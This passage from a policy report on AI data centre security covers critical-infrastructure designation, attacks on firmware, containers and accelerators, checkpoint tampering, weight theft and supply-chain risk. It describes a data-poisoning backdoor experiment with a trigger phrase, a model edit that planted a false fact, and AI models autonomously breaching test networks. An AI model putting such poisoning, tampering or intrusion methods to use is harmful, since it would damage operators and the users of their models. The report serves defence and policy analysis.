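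The American Security Project replies that demand for AI computing exceeds supply. It reports that an estimated 60 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, mainly for lack of power. It recommends fully duplicating the most important systems, including the AI hardware, and keeping spare sites hundreds of miles apart. This recommendation partly supports the objection, since each additional spare site makes any single one less vital. The objection is weaker where work can't move freely, as with classified data that only cleared sites may handle. It also fails for a fault that affects every site at once, such as a flaw in a widely used model. Fences around buildings would not prevent such a fault, so the models and the software that runs them need protection too.

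Breadth is a more serious problem for Americans for Responsible Innovation than for the American Security Project. Auburn University (2025) argued in an issue brief that the United States has stretched the term "critical infrastructure" for thirty years and has become less able to set priorities as a result. A sector that runs from chip designers to chatbot platforms would stretch the term further and include many companies whose failure would barely affect the country.

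Even the wide definition may miss some sites that should be covered. It covers facilities whose primary purpose is AI, which could exclude a general cloud site where a hospital's AI service runs alongside thousands of websites. The Amazon sites that Iran struck in March 2026 were mixed in this way. Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, rejects the sector-by-sector approach altogether and thinks it handicaps national resilience, according to HSToday's *Former NCD Kemba Walden Says Designating Critical Infrastructure Sectors ‘Handicaps’ Resilience*. AI shows the difficulty with that approach, because almost every sector on the list uses it.

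A new sector would also burden the industry with another agency to answer to and more plans and meetings. The American Security Project itself says overlapping regulations already slow the industry, and argues that they favour the largest companies and so create single points of failure. A new sector would help only if it replaced some of the existing rules, and NSM-22 gives no agency the power to set aside state law. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center and one of the three Carnegie researchers, told CyberScoop that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, but he still expects the government to designate AI developers and data centre operators eventually.

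In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, an article in The American Prospect, Boguslaw (2026) reports that designating AI data centres as critical infrastructure would make it easier for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange information about US citizens. Boguslaw's unnamed sources say the main effect would be more surveillance of people who criticise AI. Their prediction cannot be verified, but sharing information about threats is one of the stated purposes of designation, and companies may not carefully distinguish a violent plot from a noisy protest. A law on designation could limit what companies may share about people who have only objected to a project.

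### Space and the bioeconomy

Other industries sought a place on the list before AI did. Space systems and the bioeconomy, which covers industries that use living organisms or biological data to make things such as medicines and crops, were candidates before NSM-22. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* records that the memorandum reaffirmed the existing 16 sectors, so it added neither.

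Hayden says space did not become a sector because every part of the government has to agree on which agency will lead, and they could not. This had little to do with how important satellites are. Samuel Visner, who chairs the space industry's information-sharing centre, reminded the House hearing that Russia attacked a commercial satellite communications system the day before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. An industry can therefore meet the statutory definition without becoming a sector.

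AI could easily meet the same obstacle. Hayden predicts a turf war because the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury have taken prominent roles in AI policy under President Trump. Designating data centres alone would be simpler, because CISA already oversees IT and communications and could add data centres without displacing another agency. The comparison with the bioeconomy fits best if the AI sector is defined broadly. Both are then defined by a technology that many industries use, and the bioeconomy overlaps with healthcare, food and agriculture, and chemicals much as AI overlaps with IT, energy and manufacturing.

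The space industry also shows that companies can do a lot without designation. According to Visner (2026), its information-sharing centre opened a watch centre in Colorado Springs in 2023 to monitor threats to space systems, and has agreements with several US agencies, authorities of eight foreign governments and NATO. AI companies could set up something similar now, but they could not create a lead agency with a duty to assess their risks. That is why Visner and the other witnesses still favoured separate sectors for space and data centres, as the United Kingdom has.

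### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States had not designated AI data centres, or AI as a whole, as a critical infrastructure sector. Congress discussed the idea at the April hearing, and on 20 November Boguslaw said industry groups were still pushing for designation after months of lobbying.

CISA has meanwhile been moving away from sectors. CyberScoop reported that its acting director, Nick Andersen, said in March that relationships should decide which agency takes the lead with an industry, and that the government should not stick rigidly to formal designations. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, which covers a conference on airport security, reports that Andersen described AI as a capability that critical infrastructure makes possible. He called the components that AI relies on, such as communications infrastructure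 and data centres, "probably critical". His view is close to the American Security Project's boundary and rejects the wider one, but he wanted CISA to concentrate on the particular assets whose loss would do the most harm rather than on whole industries.

On 16 September, Andersen told reporters that CISA wanted experts with broad knowledge of infrastructure instead of advisers who specialise in one sector, because it needs staff who can change tasks from one day to the next (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). CISA has limited resources and is hiring generalists, so it is unlikely to want to staff a seventeenth sector.

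The framework that a new sector would join is also unsettled. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reports that the Trump administration abolished the previous framework, under which companies and officials worked together on infrastructure security, in 2025, and that DHS proposed a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. Hayden says that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA call meetings quickly about new threats and lets its director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could then add the operator of an important AI data centre without asking the President for a new sector. Kolasky considers it an open question whether ANCHOR-CI will work better than the old framework.

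Starks (2026) reported in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that CISA said in November it had picked about 100 vital infrastructure companies for talks on strengthening their systems. Choosing companies and assets individually suits the present evidence on AI data centres better than creating a new sector would, because a site that hospitals can't do without may deserve attention years before one that only trains models. However, this approach is less accountable. Sectors are public, and Congress can ask a sector's lead agency what it has done. The list of systemically important entities under NSM-22 is secret, so a hospital can't find out whether the government considers the data centre behind its AI service vital.

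## Intrusion into the computing systems: theft and tampering

An intruder who wants to copy or alter a model has to reach the machines that hold its weights. The main routes are through logins and gateways, the firmware beneath the operating system, the barriers between customers who share a machine, and the cables between sites. Tampering can be harder to notice than an outage because faulty hardware produces similar errors.

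### Stolen credentials and exposed gateways

An intruder with a valid password or access key can log in without exploiting a software flaw. Intruders collect passwords through fake login pages and find keys in code that programmers accidentally publish. The damage depends on whose login details or key the intruder has. A customer's key lets the intruder use the model at the customer's expense, while an administrator's account may give access to the storage that holds the model's weights.

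In early 2025 Microsoft disclosed a lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. The group had used customers' exposed credentials to get into Microsoft's AI services, weakened the safeguards and sold access to others. The complaint concerned misuse of the models, not theft of the weights.

Guo and Tomlinson list weaknesses in the gateway that receives requests: poor authentication, interfaces that the operator has lost track of, and careless configuration. They add that the usual permission checks often work badly for AI. A conventional program accepts narrow commands, such as a request for a particular invoice, and can check each one against a list of what the user may see. A prompt is long, free-form text, so deciding in advance which requests to allow is much harder.

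Even a security organisation can misconfigure its systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using several AI models to search a staging copy of its research platform, where it tests changes before they go live. It found and fixed a previously unknown error in the cloud settings that let attackers impersonate other users.

Operators can require a physical security key at login and issue credentials that expire within hours. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend zero trust, an approach in which the system checks every user, device and request each time, even inside the network. Zero trust reduces the number of components from which an attacker can steal the model. Guo and Tomlinson say it prevents theft even after an attacker compromises one component, which seems too strong. Some component has to read the weights to run the model, and an intruder who takes over that component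 has the same access.

### Management controllers and firmware

An intruder who takes over a server's management controller is hard to detect. Antivirus programs run on the main processor and don't monitor activity on the controller, as the security company Eclypsium points out. Malicious firmware can also survive a reinstalled operating system and a new disk, so an intruder can still get back in after losing the use of every stolen password.

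In 2025 attackers were exploiting a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's firmware for server management controllers. SecurityWeek reports that AMI's controllers are in millions of devices from makers including Dell, Lenovo and Nvidia, but Eclypsium, which discovered the flaw, had confirmed it only in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login check over the network and then control the server, install malware or permanently disable the motherboard. In June CISA (2025) added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of active exploitation. Eclypsium thinks it may be the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue. Federal civilian agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline, but this requirement doesn't apply to private data centres.

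Fixes are slow because they pass through several companies. AMI wrote a patch, each server maker had to adapt and distribute it, and operators then had to install it on every machine, which some never do. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes an earlier campaign in which attackers planted disk-wiping malware in HP controllers through a flaw that HP had fixed four years before.

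More flaws of this kind are likely to emerge. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers found 18 flaws in controller firmware from data centres and built nine working attacks. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, Moore reported 123 confirmed findings and 35 draft warnings covering eight manufacturers. According to Moore, an attacker could trivially exploit 12 to 30 per cent of remote-management devices on internal networks and 8 to 21 per cent of those on the public internet. Those figures include weak and default passwords. They come from a mixed sample of organisations, and a large AI operator may well do better.

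Moore mainly advises operators to isolate each controller, giving it its own network port, its own network segment where possible, and a unique username and password. Moore also recommends switching off IPMI, an old management protocol, and using only its successor, Redfish. This removes most of the known weaknesses but would not have stopped the attacks on MegaRAC, which exploited a flaw in the Redfish interface. Operators still need to install patches quickly.

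### Shared machines and accelerators

Cloud operators often divide one physical server among several customers, using virtual machines or containers to keep them separate. A *virtual machine* behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, while a *container* is lighter and shares the host's operating system with other containers. If a customer's program escapes from either, it may be able to read other customers' data or alter their models.

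In July 2025 the security company Wiz described an escape of this kind in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to accelerators. A customer who ran a specially prepared container could take control of the host. Wiz had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest, and Nvidia released a fix before Wiz published the details. Wiz estimated that 37 per cent of cloud environments had a vulnerable version. Many customers and operators use the same few pieces of Nvidia software, so one flaw can expose much of the industry.

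Running each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine adds a second barrier. Renting out whole servers means that no two customers share one at the same time, but a customer with full control of a server may be able to change its firmware. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious controller firmware could stay on a rented cloud server after the customer left and affect whoever rented it next. Operators should therefore check or rewrite the firmware on these servers between customers.

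Data left in an accelerator's memory can also leak without any escape. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits tested this on an AMD graphics chip and found that one program could recover about 181 megabytes from each query another user sent to a small language model, enough to reconstruct the reply. The flaw affected chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but Trail of Bits did not find it in Nvidia's.

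*GPUHammer*, a 2025 paper from the University of Toronto, measured how much harm a Rowhammer attack can do to a model. The researchers flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. One well-placed flip in a model's weights cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They found no flips on the A100, an older data-centre accelerator with high-bandwidth memory. Error-correcting memory blocks the attack on the A6000, but an operator who sells computing by the hour has a reason to leave it off, because it can slow AI work by up to 10 per cent and takes up about 6 per cent of the memory.

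### Links between sites

When several sites train one model, the updates to its weights travel between them. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept this traffic or insert themselves between sites and change it. An eavesdropper who also had a copy of the starting weights could follow the model's progress, and anyone who altered the updates could damage the model.

No case involving AI training seems to have become public, but ordinary data centres provide a precedent. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that US and British intelligence had tapped the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. The companies had treated these links as internal, and much of the traffic was unencrypted. Google then extended its encryption.

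Network equipment can encrypt such links and detect any change to the data in transit. This protects against an attacker who only has access to the cable, but not against one inside a site. All the sites in a joint run handle parts of the same model, so an intruder will look for the worst-protected one.

### Altered checkpoints and poisoned data

A checkpoint is a set of files, and anyone with permission to write to them can change the model. The next time the training run restarts, it continues from the altered version. Files in some older formats can also hide code that executes when the checkpoint loads.

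A test of general quality is unlikely to reveal a small change to a model, such as one false claim or one hidden instruction. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model with six billion weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The edited model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on a standard test for toxic language.

A digital signature is a better defence. When the system saves a checkpoint, it computes a short code from the file and signs the code with a secret key. It then checks the signature before loading the file, and the check fails if even one weight has changed. The key has to be somewhere the intruder can't reach, and the signature only proves that nobody has changed the file since the system signed it. If the training data or program was already corrupt, the system will sign a corrupt model. Guo and Tomlinson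 therefore want records of where each model and dataset came from, and a person's approval before any model goes into service.

An attacker can also *poison* the training data by adding examples that teach the model something harmful. This doesn't always require an intrusion, because developers collect text from public websites and use datasets and models made by others. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned text was 0.00016 per cent of its training data.

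The result contradicted a common assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more data. But the experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is simple, and it does not show whether 250 documents could make a far larger model insert subtle flaws into software. An outsider would struggle to get documents past a developer's filters, but an intruder who can write to the data storage zone can easily add 250 files. The developer can detect later additions by comparing stored data with signed records of what it approved, but this does not reveal poisoned documents that were there from the start. Testing the finished model helps little if the testers don't know the trigger phrase.

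### Sabotage and silent data corruption

Engineers call unreported errors from defective chips *silent data corruption*. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how storage systems fail, cites Meta's finding that it affects about one machine in 1,000. The same paper reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed six of them to silent corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

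At Meta's rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce about 20 detected events a month. If these events occur independently, the monthly count will usually fall between 11 and 29. A saboteur who caused one extra event a week would not stand out in those totals.

Ma and colleagues studied how faulty servers affect training, using 15 that a cloud company had withdrawn after they failed tests. They ran the same training on each faulty server and on a healthy one, fixing the order of every calculation so that any difference had to come from the fault. When they compared individual calculations, they found errors on 12 of the 15. On the worst server, 2.9 per cent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on the mildest, far fewer than one in a trillion were. The errors never changed a weight update by more than about 5 per cent of its size.

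The most useful finding for a saboteur is that the training loss stayed close to normal on the faulty servers during initial training, even as the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine. The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training data, and engineers watch it to see whether a run is healthy. In later fine-tuning, however, some servers produced sudden spikes in the loss, some of which ruined the model.

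Software can catch some of this corruption as it happens. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) gives detection rates for a similar method, tested by injecting faults into two small models.

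| Values corrupted | Detected in Llama 3.2-1B | Detected in Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |
| All faults | 71% | 63% |

The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps, or 0.061 per cent. An estimate based on a single alarm is rough, but even a rate several times higher would be acceptable, since a false alarm only means repeating a step. Missed faults are the bigger concern. The detector did worst when just ten values were corrupted, and a saboteur can corrupt only a few values and pick the ones that matter most. Ma and colleagues also caution that artificial faults may differ from those in real hardware.

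To tell sabotage from a defect, an operator can repeat the suspect step on several machines, using the same data and the same order of calculations. If only one machine gives the wrong answer, the cause is on that machine. Engineers can then reinstall its firmware from a trusted copy, which may remove malicious code but will not repair a defective chip, and repeat the test. If every machine gives the same strange answer, the cause is not a defective chip, and the operator should look for changes to the program, the data or the checkpoint. An accidental bug would produce the same result, so the operator also needs signed copies to compare and a record of who changed what.

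The pattern of faults can also help distinguish tampering from chip defects. Defects tend to depend on temperature and load and to recur on the same machine. Faults that appear on many machines after the same firmware update, or after the same administrator has logged in, are more suspicious. These signs are not conclusive. Ma and colleagues found that real errors come in bursts separated by long quiet periods, so a defective machine may pass the repeat test during a quiet period.

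Repeating every step would double the cost of training, but an operator can repeat a random sample. If it repeats 1 per cent of steps and a saboteur corrupts *k* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one corrupted step is 1 − 0.99^*k*. That is 63 per cent for 100 corrupted steps and 95 per cent for 300. Sampling works well against the slow, covert interference that Thiergart fears, provided that the second machine is uncompromised. It would probably miss an attacker who needs to corrupt only a few steps, and it can't detect poisoned data, which gives the same result on every machine.

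### Hardware roots of trust and confidential computing

A *hardware root of trust* is a small component whose code nobody can change after manufacture. When a server starts, this component checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. If someone has altered the firmware, the check fails and the server can halt its startup. Guo and Tomlinson consider this effective against attacks on the firmware that starts a server.

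The check only establishes who signed the firmware, so a genuine version with a known flaw can pass. The checking mechanism can also have flaws. In 2025 the security company Binarly found two vulnerabilities in Supermicro servers that let an attacker install malicious controller firmware, and one of them bypassed the controller's root of trust. Binarly's founder told Ars Technica that AI data centres were among the sites affected. Checks may also be infrequent, because a server in the middle of a long training run may not restart for weeks.

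*Confidential computing* protects data while a program is using it. Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, which exposes the data to anyone who controls the operating system. With confidential computing, the processor runs the program in an isolated area and encrypts the program's data before writing it to external memory. The processor also produces a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the hardware and software being run. A model's owner can check this report before sending the key that decrypts the weights. In principle, the owner can then run the model on a cloud operator's machines without letting the operator read it.

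Two experiments in October 2025 showed how much this depends on physical security. *Battering RAM*, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device built from about $50 of parts, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to defeat protections from Intel and AMD on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail*, by a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, did something similar for less than $1,000 on DDR5, which newer servers use. The team extracted the secret keys that sign attestations and could then forge reports, including one that made Nvidia's accelerators appear to be running in protected mode when they were not.

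Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. The experiments also required someone to open the server and install the device. Confidential computing is therefore still useful against a remote intruder who has taken over the host, but it protects a model's owner much less from a dishonest operator or technician. An owner who relies on it still needs locked racks, cameras and some assurance about who can enter the room.

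### Limits on outgoing data

If an intruder reaches the model weights, the operator can still slow the theft by limiting how fast data can leave the site. Guo and Tomlinson suggest such limits for high-security sites. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary controls of this kind to protect its weights.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Copying them out at 10 megabits a second takes about 18.5 days, during which the security team has a chance to notice. At 10 gigabits a second, it takes less than half an hour. Attackers can shorten the time by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the files to a quarter of the size, usually with only some loss of model quality.

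| Outgoing limit | Full weights, 2 TB | Compressed weights, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |

The limit has to apply to the whole site, including backups, remote administration and links to other sites. Ten connections limited to 10 megabits per second each would together let the full weights out in under two days. Sites that train a model together need very high-capacity links between them, so the operator has to treat them as one protected area and restrict what leaves the group.

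A training site with few outside connections can operate under a tight limit on outgoing data, but a busy inference site can't. A 1,000-word reply is about 6 kilobytes, so a service that sends a billion such replies a day needs about 556 megabits a second. At that rate, 2 terabytes of weights could be sent out in eight hours. If an intruder hid the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic, the theft would take 33 days and might look like normal variation. An operator could give the servers that hold the weights an outside connection that carries only text, and check whether the volume matches the requests.

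Rate limits also would not stop someone from stealing a small file, such as a description of a training method, or from carrying a disk out of the building.

### AI-assisted intrusion

Many of these attacks once required scarce experts, and AI is making that expertise easier to obtain. AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a weakly defended range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By November models could do much more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a better-protected network with no planted way in.

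OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, in a median of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

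The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. The network had automatic defences but no security team watching and responding, so the test did not measure whether a model could avoid being caught. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials but effectively began as intruders with a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the institute had disabled the safeguards against hacking that apply in public use.

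For an AI data centre, the test is most relevant to what happens after someone steals a password or takes over one server. The internal barriers between the access zone and the weights then have to hold, and Zero Energy suggests that they can't be relied on for long in an unmonitored network. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start from outside separately from those that start with an existing foothold. The test is less informative about a site with a good security team, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that such tests should include active defenders. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had made in the same system, so a site that doesn't fully clean up after a break-in may take less time and money to attack again.

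Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17 per cent of the hard ones. These scores are much less complete than those on Zero Energy, though they come from the older Astra model.

The $1,000 budget of RAND's OC1 tier would pay for five typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs. But a hobbyist can't easily buy the version that AISI tested, because OpenAI reserves a more permissive model for approved security users and monitors them. Such controls don't bind people who download open-weight models. The Decoder reported that these models trail by about seven months on AISI's weaker range. If the lag is the same on Zero Energy, anyone could download a model that beats it by about the middle of 2027.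 A range test that cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost $1.19 with the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although that is the price of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

AI also changes what a small team can find. Moore used several AI models to examine 282 versions of management controller firmware from 40 manufacturers. The work used 38 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, in about a month. Half the tokens went on measuring how common the weaknesses were, and only 6 per cent on developing attacks. By RAND's 2024 figures, a search this broad would have suggested a team of specialists.

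Defenders can use the same tools, as AISI did on its own cloud platform. How much they gain depends on who can fix the flaws they find. AISI controlled the faulty setting and could correct it during the two-week exercise. A data centre operator that finds a flaw in a management controller has to wait for the manufacturer to release new firmware and then install it on thousands of servers, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it immediately.

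## Compromised equipment and insiders

Most of the intrusions described so far start outside the site, with a stolen password or an exposed interface, whereas compromised equipment and insiders are already trusted when they enter. Fences, firewalls and login checks therefore do little against a tampered component in an expected delivery or a dishonest technician with a valid badge. An operator can vet equipment and people more closely before trusting them, and limit the harm any one component or person could do.

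The new US embassy in Moscow had both problems. Soviet contractors cast concrete sections for the building off site, where American inspectors could not watch, and hid listening devices in them. The United States stopped work in 1985 and eventually replaced the top floors, using American workers with security clearances. The building opened in 2000.

### Where the parts come from

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators, whichever company designs them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Other firms mount the chips on printed circuit boards and assemble the servers. Optical transceivers, small plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back, connect the servers to fibre-optic cables. A site with 100,000 accelerators needs hundreds of thousands of transceivers.

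US technology companies regularly buy equipment from Chinese firms, according to the American Security Project, including circuit boards from Victory Giant, transceivers from Innolight and, more recently, liquid-cooling parts from Lingyi iTech and Feilong. Chinese firms make two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, or 56 per cent, according to Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*. By either estimate, US operators would struggle to replace Chinese transceivers quickly.

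| Part | Main sources | Runs its own code? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two South Korean firms and one American | Very little |
| Printed circuit boards | China and Taiwan, among others | Only once chips are fitted |
| Optical transceivers | Mostly Chinese firms | Yes |
| Liquid-cooling equipment | Several countries, increasingly China | The controllers do |
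| Power distribution and building controls | A few vendors with opaque supply chains | Yes |
| Large transformers | A few manufacturers in several countries | Only attached monitors |

A data centre may depend on parts that run no code and so can't be used for spying. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. The study finds that many critical components are built mostly or exclusively in China, and it mentions Chinese generators and transformers. This finding seems too broad for the largest transformers, which US buyers import mainly from countries such as Mexico and South Korea.

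### Hidden functions, unintended flaws and withheld supply

Someone in the supply chain may deliberately add a *hidden function*, such as a circuit that shuts the device down on a signal. An *unintended flaw* is a mistake that any attacker who finds it can exploit. *Withheld supply* means a company or government stops selling a part or its spares. Buying from a friendlier country helps with hidden functions and withheld supply, but much less with unintended flaws. For example, in 2025 the security company Forescout reported 46 vulnerabilities in solar equipment from two Chinese manufacturers and a German one.

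States have used hidden functions in equipment. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment and installed surveillance devices before sending them on. In 2024 Israel sold Hezbollah thousands of pagers that contained explosives. Public evidence of Chinese tampering with data centre hardware is much weaker. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had planted chips on Supermicro server boards, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it and nobody has publicly produced such a board. In May 2025 Reuters cited unnamed sources who said experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Reuters did not name the manufacturers or establish what the devices were for.

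Gladstone's evidence is also hard to assess. Perrigo reports that Gladstone's researchers heard of an attack on one component that could have shut an AI data centre for months. They didn't name the company or the component, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had tampered with the part before delivery.

The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because antivirus programs and firewalls can't normally detect malicious circuits inside a chip. What a compromised component could do depends on its position. A doctored transceiver could stop traffic, or perhaps corrupt it. To steal model weights, it would also need a way to send them out of the building, and it couldn't read traffic that the servers had encrypted. Sabotage is therefore its more plausible use. A doctored management controller could help with both sabotage and theft.

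The evidence for unintended flaws is much stronger, since attackers have already exploited firmware flaws in server management controllers.

China has also withheld supplies, though it is not publicly known to have done so to stop the repair of an American AI data centre. It restricted exports of rare earth metals in April 2025, and in October it blocked exports of chips from the Dutch-based company Nexperia, which disrupted car production. Gladstone expects that if China thinks the United States is close to superintelligence, it will delay generators, transformers and other parts, and lead times will "lengthen mysteriously". Many parts are already on back order for years, so buyers would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary shortage.

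### US restrictions on foreign equipment

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates most electronic devices because they emit radio waves. New models generally need its authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and it refuses authorisation to equipment on its Covered List of security risks. The FCC can add equipment to the list only after a finding by Congress, a national security agency or a qualified interagency body, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains.

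Manufacturers could once avoid much of the list's effect by putting a listed company's chips in their own products. The FCC largely closed this loophole in July 2026 with an order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). It now refuses any device that contains a listed company's "logic-bearing" component, such as a semiconductor, wireless module or management controller, if it would have refused the whole device from that company. For example, it refuses a new telecoms router with a Huawei chip because it would refuse a Huawei router.

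The FCC declined to ban components from every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, saying the evidence it had received did not support such a ban. As a result, the new rule did not cover Chinese transceivers, Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in September in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. That may soon change, because the FCC was working on a separate ban on new Chinese models and hoped to publish it in 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). The stated aim is to prevent data theft, malware and disruption. Stanciuc expects large US cloud companies to bear much of the cost.

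On 28 July the FCC also listed foreign-produced power inverters, which turn direct current from batteries or solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) links the ban to the power supply for AI data centres. According to Morgan Lewis, the interagency body behind the ban warned that someone could disable connected inverters remotely or use them for surveillance. Reuters reported that someone in China had switched off inverters in the United States in November 2024, during a dispute between two suppliers.

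The FCC (2026) narrowed the ban on 20 August after a new finding by the Pentagon. The ban now covers only inverters that can both feed power to the public grid and connect to a network, by cable or wirelessly. It exempts those that count as American under a manufacturing tax credit or federal purchasing rules. Many backup battery systems in data centres never send power to the grid, so the ban would not cover their inverters. An attacker who shut those inverters down could still stop a site, but the Pentagon was concerned with the grid and judged that operators could generally manage local failures.

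The FCC restricts security cameras from the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua for some purposes, including guarding critical infrastructure. In 2024 a federal appeals court found the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure too broad because it included everything "connected to" a critical sector. The July order adopts the statutory definition and, as guidance, includes systems that serve the 16 existing sectors by providing any of 55 "national critical functions" on a government list. An AI data centre that provides one of these functions could therefore qualify as critical infrastructure without a sector of its own.

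The bans mainly affect new models. Companies can generally keep buying models that the FCC has already authorised, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) considers this too weak, because thousands of authorised devices with parts from listed companies remain in use. But stricter rules could weaken security. The FCC had to waive its existing limits on changing listed equipment because they would have blocked security updates for foreign-made drones and routers.

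The industry association CCIA (2026) thinks the rules are already too broad. It estimates that the FCC's 2026 listings could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the proposed rules pass. The $5.3 billion is about $1 billion a year across all affected industries, a fraction of the cost of one large training campus. AI data centres can probably bear the cost if replacement parts are available, but a shortage of transceivers could delay a campus, and that delay could cost far more than the difference in price.

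The Commerce Department has a broader power under a 2019 executive order. Its rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) let it prohibit transactions that involve foreign adversaries, including purchases of software and services. IAPS wants the department to map which AI data centre components come from China and then write an ICTS rule that discourages their use. In February 2026, however, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved planned restrictions on Chinese data centre equipment before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

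The FCC has since done much of this work instead of the Commerce Department. *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes this as an apparent change of policy. Jeydel writes in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the change raises serious questions about the future of Commerce's ICTS office. One drawback for data centres is that the FCC authorises products, so it is less suited to judging a maintenance contract that gives a foreign supplier remote access to a cooling plant.

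### What operators can check

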